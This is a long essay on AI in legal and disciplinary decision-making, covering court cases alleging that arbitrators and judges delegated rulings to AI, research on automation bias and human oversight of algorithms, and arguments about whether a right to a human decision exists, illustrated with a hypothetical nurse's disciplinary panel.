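The weakest step is inferring delegation from fake references. The arbitrator may have decided for himself that a notice about two and a half years overdue was too late, and then asked a chatbot for authorities to put in the footnotes. The award would look the same. He would have been careless about the law, but not have let a machine choose the winner. The judge's point about writing reasons partly answers this, because an arbitrator who delegates the reasons gives up the part of the work that might have changed his mind. But this is better support for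 the conclusion that he delegated the justification than that he delegated the outcome.

Some of the judge's general remarks about AI also seem out of date. He wrote that computer programs follow programmed logic designed to give a predetermined result, and that this makes them unsuitable for discretionary decisions. Language models don't work like that, although Katz and Zamir found them more rigid than people in applying legal rules. The annulment doesn't depend on these remarks, since the same argument would apply if the arbitrator had delegated his reasons to another person, however capable.

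### Two American cases that did not decide the question

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant who had lost an arbitration against a video game company asked a federal court in California to annul the award, alleging that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. According to a second article on Mondaq, his evidence was that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT to write an article, wanted to finish the case before a trip, and issued a 29-page award shortly after the last written arguments. The award also allegedly mentioned facts that nobody had presented. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* quotes the legal argument that courts annul awards when an arbitrator hands the decision to another person and must do the same when he hands it to an AI.

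The court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction over the dispute. It did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether the comparison with another person is a good one.

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, Phillips had lost a ruling in a Nevada state court and sued the judge, claiming that she had left the decision entirely to AI. American judges are immune from such lawsuits unless they act wholly without jurisdiction or do something that isn't a judicial act. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied because a ruling made without any human judgment was not a judge's ruling.

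Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that the federal judge, Gloria Navarro, rejected both arguments. Whether an act is judicial depends on factors such as whether judges normally do it and whether it concerned a case before the judge, and issuing a decision in a pending case clearly qualifies. She did not determine whether the state judge had used AI or whether doing so would have been lawful. Immunity protects a judge only from being sued, and does not make the ruling correct or prevent a higher court from reversing it.

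| Case | Allegation | What the court decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* | The arbitrator delegated part of his decision to AI | He did, on the balance of probabilities, and the award is annulled | Minor uses of AI, and what happens on an ordinary appeal |
| *LaPaglia v. Valve* | The arbitrator outsourced his role to AI | The court has no jurisdiction | Everything about AI |
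| *Phillips v. Parlade* | The judge left the whole ruling to AI | She is immune from the lawsuit | Whether she used AI, and whether judges may |

Phillips might have lost the same way even with perfect evidence. The care home won on weaker evidence, partly because it asked the court to undo the decision, while Phillips wanted the judge to pay damages for it.

### Telling assistance from delegation

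Mayer Brown sums up the Quebec judgment by saying that AI may assist but must not drive the decision. Nearly all the rules above set a similar limit, but what that limit requires is surprisingly hard to say.

Many of them insist that the judge remains responsible for whatever she signs. This can't distinguish assistance from delegation, because she would be just as responsible if a program had done everything. The same follows from Lenk and Maring's claim that people can delegate tasks without losing moral responsibility.

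Lists of tasks are more helpful. Translating a paragraph is clearly different from deciding whether a witness lied, and a judge in Quebec can tell from the guidelines that she may ask a system to do only the first. The lists are less useful for tasks such as summarising a file or picking out relevant precedents, which can be preparation in one case and most of the decision in another.

The second Mondaq article suggests looking at whether the arbitrator reached his conclusions before using AI. An arbitrator who has AI review the record and produce a ruling, with little analysis of his own, is in a weak position. His position is stronger if he settles the facts and the law first and then uses AI to write up his conclusions. This test fits what Birss said about ChatGPT and is probably the most useful one available.

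By that test the AI Arbitrator works in the wrong order, because the program analyses the case before the human arbitrator has written anything. This is also hard to reconcile with the association's own standards for AI, under which arbitrators are to rely on direct review of the evidence and on reasoned deliberation. The best defence is that the builder and the hospital agreed to the procedure. Their consent answers the Quebec judge's point about the parties' choice, but not his point about writing, because an arbitrator who edits a finished draft still skips the work that might have shown him that his first impression was wrong.

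Outsiders have even more trouble applying the test, since they see only the finished decision. The care home could prove its case because the references were fake. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell without such obvious mistakes. LaPaglia, for example, pointed to a quick award and an arbitrator's planned holiday, which prove very little. As models invent fewer references, courts will probably catch fewer people who delegate, even if delegation becomes more common.

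If every court required judges to keep the model's output and disclose how they used it, as the Philippine rules do, an appeal court could compare the model's draft with the final decision. But such records may reveal a judge's deliberations, which courts keep secret for good reasons. The Quebec judge used that secrecy as an argument against delegating to AI, but it also hides delegation when it happens. Even full access to the records would not always show whether a judge had delegated the decision, since a judge who signs an unchanged draft may have checked every line and agreed with it.

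Totals across many cases avoid most of these problems. The American Arbitration Association runs the AI Arbitrator on its own platform, so it should be able to count how often human arbitrators change a draft's outcome. It should also be able to publish that figure without revealing anything about a particular dispute. If arbitrators almost never changed the outcome, the drafts might be very good, or the arbitrators might not be reading them closely. To find out which, the association could have other arbitrators decide some of the same cases without seeing the draft.

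## Do people still decide when a machine prepares the judgement?

Suppose a program prepares a file for the nurse's disciplinary panel, with a summary of the evidence, an analysis under the nursing code, and a draft verdict suspending her for twelve months. The three members may change anything before they sign. If they sign the verdict unchanged, their signatures won't show how closely they read it, as with the AI Arbitrator's drafts.

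### How a prepared file narrows the decision

Like the judge whose chronology lacked the manager's email, the panel may never learn of the staff cut if the program leaves out the rota. The draft also determines which question the panel starts with. If that question is "Did she breach the code?", the panel will spend its time on the nurse. Starting with "How did this patient get an overdose?" will soon lead it to the maker and the hospital. Even using AI only for legal research can narrow a decision. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey in which over 60% of US federal judges had used an AI tool in their work, most often for research, though only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

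The proposed twelve months matter too, because people who have seen a number tend to stay near it, even when it is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 167 US magistrate judges how much they would award in a serious injury claim. Some of the judges first had to rule on a hopeless motion to dismiss the claim because it might be worth less than $75,000. These judges awarded about $880,000 on average, and the others awarded about $1.25 million. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several later studies that also found anchoring in judges.

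Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without checking it independently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists who use AI, measures it separately from anchoring. It counts automation bias when an expert who was right alone gives a wrong answer after seeing the program's wrong advice. It measures anchoring as the distance the expert moved towards the program's figure, divided by that distance plus the distance still left. A panel member who first thought of two months, saw the program's figure of twelve and settled on seven has moved five months with five to go, which gives 5/(5 + 5) = 0.5.

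Reviewers may also lack time. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant because the defendant never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports that the court's lawyers have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented any judgment. The reviewers worked without AI and gave the requests little scrutiny, so a program that drafted the decisions would not have replaced much.

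Disagreeing with a recommendation can also expose a person to more blame. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. Bail judges already had each defendant's computed risk level, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent, after allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk level. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it.

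Evidence from elections also supports this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) reports that just before a re-election vote, bail judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed. A panel member who expects headlines about a dangerous nurse has a similar reason to sign the draft.

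### Advice whose influence people don't notice

Machine advice also influences people on purely moral questions. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 767 Americans one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT for or against the sacrifice. Their judgements tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without it.

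The study used an early chatbot and the participants' answers had no real consequences, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a disciplinary panel. It is more worrying that participants overestimated their own independence. If panel members don't notice when a draft has swayed them, asking them afterwards whether they made up their own minds is a poor test.

### Overriding the machine

Judges often override programs' recommendations. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw a program's bail recommendation in only some cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 75% when the judge had. Seeing it did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. The program alone did worse than the judge, largely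 because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found nearly the opposite in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there overrode 18% of recommendations, including more than half of those to detain. The paper compared the defendants each judge released with those the algorithm would have released at the same release rate. By this standard, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

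The two results conflict less than they appear to. The Dane County comparison penalizes an algorithm for being too harsh, whereas the other study removes differences in harshness and tests only the ability to tell risky defendants from safe ones. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend detaining too many of them. The studies also covered different places and algorithms.

The judges who beat the algorithm seem to have used information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than their colleagues to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. This weakens the case for simply telling all judges to use their discretion. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes earlier research in Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for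 similar white ones. In Virginia, however, judges gave young defendants shorter sentences than their risk scores suggested, which offset some of the tool's harshness towards them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) adds that Virginia's judges used the scores less over time.

Researchers can check a decision to release a defendant on bail, because the defendant either appears in court or doesn't, but nothing that happens later will show whether the nurse deserved twelve months. A regulator therefore can't use outcomes to find out which panel members override well, and has to compare their verdicts with those of other careful people.

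### Professionals checking a model's work

To test whether a program could help the Los Angeles court, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave them real case files. Half the reviews included recommendations from a system built on GPT-4.1, with links to the passages it relied on. On average, students with this help judged a requirement correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the system's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

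The answers in these tasks were easy to check, and the students had ten minutes per case, not four. If the system reports the date of a last payment and highlights the sentence that gives it, a student can confirm it in seconds. But no sentence in the file settles a conclusion such as "she showed too little concern for the patient".

Citations can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. How they responded depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported the system's answer.

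| Situation | A source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| System right, physician wrong: physician adopted the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| System wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions, and the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. But a draft could still mislead the panel in the same way. If it quotes the hospital's rule against overriding alarms, it looks well supported, even if the next page of the rule book contains an exception that clears her.

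In a trial of AI in lung pathology, one in ten of the AI's wrong answers misled readers. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that readers were misled in 12 of those. As a share of all observations, this is 0.2%, which seems more reassuring but mostly reflects the model's accuracy. Reports on human oversight should always state how often people are misled when the machine is wrong, since the person is there for those cases.

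### Measuring a person's own contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much a person adds to a joint decision. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. If Z is the final decision and Y is everything the machine supplied, the person's share is

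Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The denominator is the uncertainty about the decision before one knows what the machine supplied. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, which the model attributes to the person.

Imagine that a program recommends finding fault in 50 of 100 cases and clearing the nurse in the other 50, and that the panel follows it in 45 of each. The panel then finds fault in 45 + 5 = 50 cases, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, the panel follows it with probability 0.9, so

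H(Z | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The panel's share is 47%, although it changed only one verdict in ten. Other ways of working show what the measure leaves out.

| What the panel does with the same 100 recommendations | Its share |
|---|---|
| Signs every one unread | 0% |
| Studies every file and agrees every time | 0% |
| Follows 99% of them | 8% |
| Follows 90% of them | 47% |
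| Reverses every one | 0% |
| Ignores them and tosses a coin | 100% |

The measure shows how predictable the panel's verdicts are from the program's, but not whether anyone thought about them or got them right. It also doesn't distinguish influence from independent agreement. On Dane County's figures, the formula gives the judge a share of only about 91% even in cases where the judge saw no recommendation and decided alone, because the judge and the algorithm both used the defendant's criminal record and so often agreed. In cases where the judge saw a recommendation, the share is about 83%. The drop between the two is a better, though rough, indication of the algorithm's influence.

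Douer and Meyer's most important result assumes a perfectly rational person who has the last word, knows how good the machine is and shares its designers' priorities. If the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling the two kinds of case apart, the person's share falls below 20%, and at three times as good it is close to zero. Human control can therefore become nominal even when the person is neither lazy nor biased, because deferring is sensible. The share rises again, to 40 or 50% in one of their examples, when the person weighs the two kinds of mistake very differently from the machine's designers. For example, a panel that thinks ruining an innocent nurse is much worse than sparing a careless one has a reason to depart from a program that treats both errors alike.

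*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tested the model in an experiment. People's contributions were mostly close to the model's predictions, and people judged their own contributions quite accurately. This accuracy contrasts with the trolley study, perhaps because it is easier for people to notice how often they follow a detector than how much a moral argument has swayed them.

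The model also assumes that people and machines don't change over time. It averages over many decisions, so unlike Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, it can't be applied to one nurse's case. It also measures only causal contribution, so a panel that signs everything unread has a share of zero, even though it is very much to blame for doing so.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the tendency to blame the nearest operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and she argued that human operators who had little control often take the blame in a similar way, protecting the automated system and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. A panel member who signed a bad draft after four minutes with the file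 could end up in the same position as the nurse beside the pump.

People are also willing to blame the machine. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two studies of 200 people each, using cases from a real risk assessment tool. In one study the AI advised on bail, and in the other it made the decision. Participants blamed AI systems about as much as humans who did the same job, and expected both to justify themselves, but they assigned humans more of the duty to carry out and oversee the task. Because the studies compared an AI with a human in the same role, they don't show how people would divide the blame between a judge and the program advising her.

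A later paper, *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022), argues that explanations could make this worse. A program that gives reasons looks more like someone who can be at fault, which draws attention away from its developers. Explanations can also make the people it judges seem to have more control over the result than they do. If the explanation is that the program would have cleared the nurse had she read the information sheet, people may conclude that she controlled the result.

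In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too. Together with Albright's results, this suggests that professionals share the blame for an error when they defer to a wrong machine but bear it alone when they overrule a correct one. This could give a cautious panel member a reason to defer to the machine that has nothing to do with what the nurse did.

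### Can oversight be made to work?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems seem safe and shift responsibility from the agencies and companies that chose the systems to the staff who use them. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start using it.

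The failures Green describes may result from how particular reviews were set up. The law students caught most of the errors when they had a checklist, linked evidence and ten minutes. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists what a human reviewer needs: proposals she can understand, enough familiarity with how the system works, the ability to consider the moral and legal aspects of each case, and freedom from time pressure. In Los Angeles, there is time pressure even without AI. Buddeberg also doubts that organisations can always find people who meet the other conditions.

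This reply is right that oversight can work, but it supports Green's demand for evidence beforehand more than it refutes him. Training people to use a tool is not enough either. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani judges into three groups and found that those given an AI assistant and training tailored to it were more likely to adopt the assistant. A court also needs to know whether its judges notice when the assistant is wrong.

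Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact account of what oversight should achieve in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system, including the people in it, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

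One could test for tracking by adding forty false alarms to the nurse's file, or removing the exception that clears her, and checking whether the final verdict changes as it should. A panel that always agrees with a good program may pass this test, but a panel will fail if it overrides a third of the program's drafts on a whim. People can have this kind of control without changing the outcome every time. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal may not touch it for a whole lesson, but she is still in control if she is watching and would brake if necessary.

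Tracing is harder for the panel to meet, because it requires one person who understands the whole system. The panel's members may know the nursing code well but not know that the program tends to leave out rotas, while the program's developers know that but have never thought about nurses. The condition also allows the responsible person to be a distant designer, which may not satisfy a nurse who wants an answer from the people in front of her.

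### Three remedies

The most obvious remedy is to have panel members write down a verdict before they see the draft. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) partly supports this. Designs that made people think first, for instance by committing to an answer, reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. But the physicians in Chanda's study also answered first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors consulted AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both orders improved their diagnoses compared with conventional resources, so a hospital can try the safer order, in which doctors form their opinion first, and still benefit from AI.

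If the members work from the program's summary, deciding before they see its draft helps little, because they will overlook the rota too. They need the original file. They should also keep their first verdict on record so that a regulator can calculate how far drafts move them.

Another remedy, already suggested for the AI Arbitrator, is to have a second panel decide a random sample of cases in full without the draft. If 5% of a regulator's verdicts are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong verdict (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The method finds problems that nobody suspected, but the second panel still has to recognise the error, and a nurse whose case isn't picked gains nothing directly. Worledge and colleagues' audit did this for Los Angeles. Three readers judged each case and took about 14 minutes each, so it took about 42 minutes of work to check a decision that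 the court had made in four minutes.

Finally, panels could record their reasons for agreeing. When an organisation asks for reasons only if someone departs from a recommendation, disagreeing takes more work, which gives members another reason to agree. Requiring reasons in both cases would remove that incentive, though members could copy theirs from the draft or ask a model to write them. It would be better to ask for something the draft can't supply, such as the strongest point in the nurse's favour that it omits, or a document it never cites. Nobody seems to have tested this on disciplinary panels. Like the other two remedies, it takes time, and a regulator that bought the program to get through more cases per day will be tempted to drop it first.

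## Must the final verdict and the standards remain human?

If a panel signs nearly all of a program's drafts unchanged, the regulator may wonder why it still pays for a panel. It could let the program suspend nurses directly. Many people would object that the verdict must stay with people, and they would probably object more strongly if the program also rewrote the nursing code. They could mean any of these things:

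- A machine cannot do it, because whatever it produced would not be a verdict or a standard.
- A machine could do it but should not, however good it became.
- A machine should not do it yet, because current systems are too unreliable or too poorly understood.

The claim that a machine cannot give a binding verdict is weak if "binding" means legally binding. On Hart's account, if Parliament enacted that the program's findings suspend nurses, and officials complied, the nurse could not lawfully work, even if the finding was not a judgement in the moral sense discussed earlier. Similarly, a machine can write a nursing code, which becomes a standard once a body with the authority to adopt it does so. The dispute is therefore about whether people should allow machines to fill these roles, and whether better systems would change the answer.

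### Who answers for the verdict?

A nurse who loses her career can demand to know why, and somebody ought to have to answer her. This gives an argument for keeping a person somewhere in the process:

1. Nobody should suffer a serious verdict unless someone is answerable for it.
2. A machine is not answerable. It can print reasons, but they are not its own, and it loses nothing if they are bad.
3. So someone else has to answer for the machine's verdict, and to do that they must judge whether it worked properly.
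4. If another machine does this judging, someone has to answer for that machine too.
5. The chain must therefore end with someone answerable, which at present means a person or an organisation of people.

The argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that a person has to decide each case. The director of a hospital laboratory answers for thousands of blood tests that she never sees. In the same way, the head of the nursing regulator could answer for a program's verdicts by showing that his staff had tested and audited the program.

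The stronger conclusion also requires the plausible premise that the answer must be about the nurse's own case. If she asks why she lost her licence, and the head of the regulator replies that the program gets 97 cases in 100 right, he has defended using the program without telling her what she did wrong or showing that her case isn't one of the three it gets wrong.

A program can supply reasons about a person's case for an official to adopt, but it may be unclear whose reasons they are. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time needed to rule on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. A program drafts the ruling, and a human referee signs it if she agrees. If she disagrees, she revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. This gives her an incentive to sign. Recommendations may have given Kentucky's bail judges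 a similar incentive to go along with them.

Human evaluators face the same regress. A disciplinary panel answers to a court, that court answers to a court of appeal, and the highest court answers to no other court. Its judges publish their reasons, other people criticise those reasons, and many countries have some way to remove a judge for misconduct. This arrangement is also imperfect, but the people at the end of the chain can reply to criticism and lose their positions, and a machine could not yet take their place.

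The chain might also end with someone it would be unfair to blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot in principle predict what it will do, so we cannot hold them responsible for it. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

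Suppose the program suspends the nurse because of a quirk that its developers and auditors looked for but missed. They didn't know about the quirk, so they may not deserve blame. But whoever let the program end careers knew it was unpredictable, and may be to blame if taking that risk was unreasonable. If the program makes fewer mistakes than the panel it replaced, using it was probably reasonable, and then nobody is to blame for its rare mistakes.

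That can happen without machines too, for example if a forged rota deceives a careful panel. The regulator can compensate the nurse in either case. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate the culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame, from gaps in accountability, where nobody can explain a decision to those it affects. The accountability gap seems worse for the nurse, because nobody may ever be able to tell her about the quirk, whereas the panel can tell her about the forged rota once someone discovers it. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, adds that it may be hard to find one responsible person when many companies contribute to a system, which could erode the right to an effective remedy.

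A more accurate program would wrong fewer nurses, but relying on it would also be more reasonable, so there would less often be anyone to blame for the remaining errors. A program whose workings people could inspect would narrow the accountability gap. Neither improvement would make the program itself answerable. For that, it would need reasons of its own and something to lose, and people would need a way to hold it to account.

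### The claimed right to a human decision

Another argument is that the nurse is owed a judge who shares her vulnerability, even if a machine would reach the same verdict. The members of her panel could lose their own careers, and any of them could one day be the patient attached to the pump.

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025) that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge. She applies this to small claims too, because the people who bring them may badly need the money. She quotes Pakistan's Supreme Court, which said in 2025 that the legitimacy of justice comes from the belief "that a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience".

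*Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human being") argues that the fair-trial articles of two major human rights treaties already implicitly require human judges. This may be a correct reading of the treaties. But their drafters had no machine judges to consider in the mid-twentieth century, so their assumption that judges would be human is weak evidence of what people are owed.

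The legal scholar Yuval Shany defends the right to a human decision partly by showing how widely governments have accepted it. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, he traces it from a French law of 1978 to later European, Chinese and African rules. He concluded in 2023 that it was well on its way to becoming a universal human right, although some laws ban certain automated decisions while others let people opt out or appeal. He also reports lawmakers' moral concerns, such as arbitrary power, discrimination, and decisions that lack empathy and replace a person with her "data shadow". Wide acceptance shows that governments find these reasons attractive, which is some evidence for the right but doesn't establish it. In a longer article (2023), Shany calls his criteria for assessing new rights mostly descriptive.

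Another objection, raised in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, is that deciding someone's fate implies a hierarchy, so automated decisions may suggest that machines stand above people. The objection is less convincing when a regulator runs the program, because the regulator already stood above the nurse.

Aziz Huq, a law professor in Chicago, is the best-known critic of the right. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) first points out that people choose every program's data and goals, so no decision is purely a machine's. The right therefore makes sense only if it requires a person to step in after the program has assessed someone. He then rejects the usual reasons for requiring this.

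| Reason for requiring a person | Huq's reply |
|---|---|
| People are more accurate | For predictions that both can make, machines often make fewer errors |
| People can explain themselves | Human decisions are roughly as opaque as a machine's |
| People can show mercy | Mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it |
| People keep powerful organisations in check | Scattered individuals with one case each are badly placed to do this |

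Huq thinks a machine may even respect people's dignity better than a human decision-maker does. Someone who appears before a human decision-maker has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, who may dislike her. A nurse who would have to describe a breakdown to three senior colleagues might well prefer a program.

Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an American whom an automated background check wrongly flagged when she applied for housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq agrees this is troubling, but doubts that a human check on every decision is the remedy, because extra procedure can do more harm than good. He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

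This is a good answer for background checks, but Huq's criticism barely applies to the nurse. He limits machine decisions to predictions made in large numbers from plenty of past data, and says that machines are not suited to decisions with an ethical component. Deciding whether forty false alarms excuse the nurse's override clearly has one. In 2020 he would presumably have kept her panel because machines could not yet make such decisions. Language models now give verdicts with reasons on questions like hers, though their quality is uneven, and this reason for keeping the panel gets weaker as they improve.

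The claim about shared vulnerability doesn't depend on accuracy, so more accurate systems would not weaken it. But human judges often share very little with the people they judge. A judge who has always owned her home can evict a tenant. Those who share most with the nurse may also be too lenient, because they fear the same accusation. All human judges have only two things in common with the nurse: they can suffer, and others can judge them in turn. It is unclear whether this is enough to give the nurse a right to a human judge.

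If the right depends instead on what people happen to find respectful, it may not last. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may eventually demand decisions by AI.

Some positions fall in between. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed at everything it was supposed to achieve, and wants the law to protect human agency by other means. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose a right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. The nurse may care less about who made the first decision than about being able to challenge the finding before someone who can overturn it. But she would need to do so before the suspension took effect, because winning a year later would not restore the time she had lost.

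### The case for a machine's verdict

People who would let machines decide start with the failings of the present system. Human judges are inconsistent, many people never get to see one, and a right to a human judge is of little use to someone who will wait years for one. Satterthwaite cites a 2019 survey in which 49% of respondents had had a legal problem in the previous two years, and fewer than a third of those had sought advice about it. Brazil had over 80 million cases waiting for judgment. Its Supreme Court uses a system called VICTOR that completes an admissibility check in seconds, while a person takes 44 minutes on average.

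Satterthwaite accepts that some uses of AI may be worth the risk in such conditions, but worries that governments will give poor people cheap programs in place of lawyers. One possible compromise is a quick automated decision that can be appealed to a person. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, describes an Estonian plan of this kind for claims of up to €7,000. Estonia's justice ministry later denied that it was building a robot judge. Such a scheme would be fair only if someone without a lawyer could appeal easily and cheaply.

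The argument from cost is strongest where cases are numerous and the stakes are small. It is much weaker in the nurse's case, because regulatory decisions that end careers are far rarer than court decisions on debt claims, and a society with enough money to train nurses can also afford to give them hearings.

Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that people's bad decisions don't show that machines would do better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They are right that a panel's bias does not prove the program's worth. But someone who defends the panel for its emotional engagement should also show that this engagement improves its verdicts, rather than just helping nurses the panel likes.

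Some philosophers have described good judgement in terms that partly fit a machine. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine them all, has no personal interest or passion in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. A program can read a whole case file without getting tired and has no personal ties to the people involved. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu drew on Firth's idea to propose an "artificial moral advisor" that would tell users what follows from their own moral principles.

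Current models are still far from Firth's ideal observer. They change some verdicts when someone rewords the facts, and the companies that train them have interests of their own. They may also be unable to imagine anything vividly, if that requires experience. Better systems could at least overcome the inconsistency. But Firth was explaining what makes a judgement correct, and he gave his observer no power over anyone, so a regulator could accept his whole theory and use it only to criticise the panel.

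The most direct objection to human authority is that judges should be chosen by ability, not species. Rejecting a better judge because it is not human does look like prejudice. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh, who says we should in principle accept software as a judge if it could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund replies to experts who claim power: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The best nurse in the country can't suspend a colleague, because nobody has given her that power. Likewise, a machine's ability would not give it authority. It could someday hold authority if people appointed it, and they would be wise to keep the power to dismiss it.

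Better systems would weaken the case against appointing one to give final verdicts, though people would still have to appoint it. Minor and reversible verdicts therefore seem to need a human judge only until systems improve. The nurse's claim to an answer about her own case is a further reason to keep people in charge of verdicts that end careers, at least until some machine can be answerable for them.

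### Deferring to a reliable adviser

The regulator could keep the panel but tell it to follow the program's moral advice. The panel might then reach correct verdicts without understanding why they are correct. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) illustrates this problem with Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. A friend whom Eleanor knows to be reliable tells her that it is wrong, and she believes it without thinking the matter through. If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

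According to Hills, understanding why something is wrong includes being able to explain it in one's own words and to draw the right conclusion in a similar case. A panel that only defers to the program may suspend the right nurses, but it can't explain a suspension beyond repeating the program's text, and it won't know what to do when a new kind of pump makes the old advice irrelevant.

Paulina Sliwa replied in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that good people often seek moral advice, particularly when they have reason to distrust their own judgement. A panel member who used to work with the nurse may do better to trust an impartial adviser than to work everything out herself. Advice can also include reasons that help people understand. The nurse could fairly object if the panel gave her a worse verdict in order to exercise its own moral understanding.

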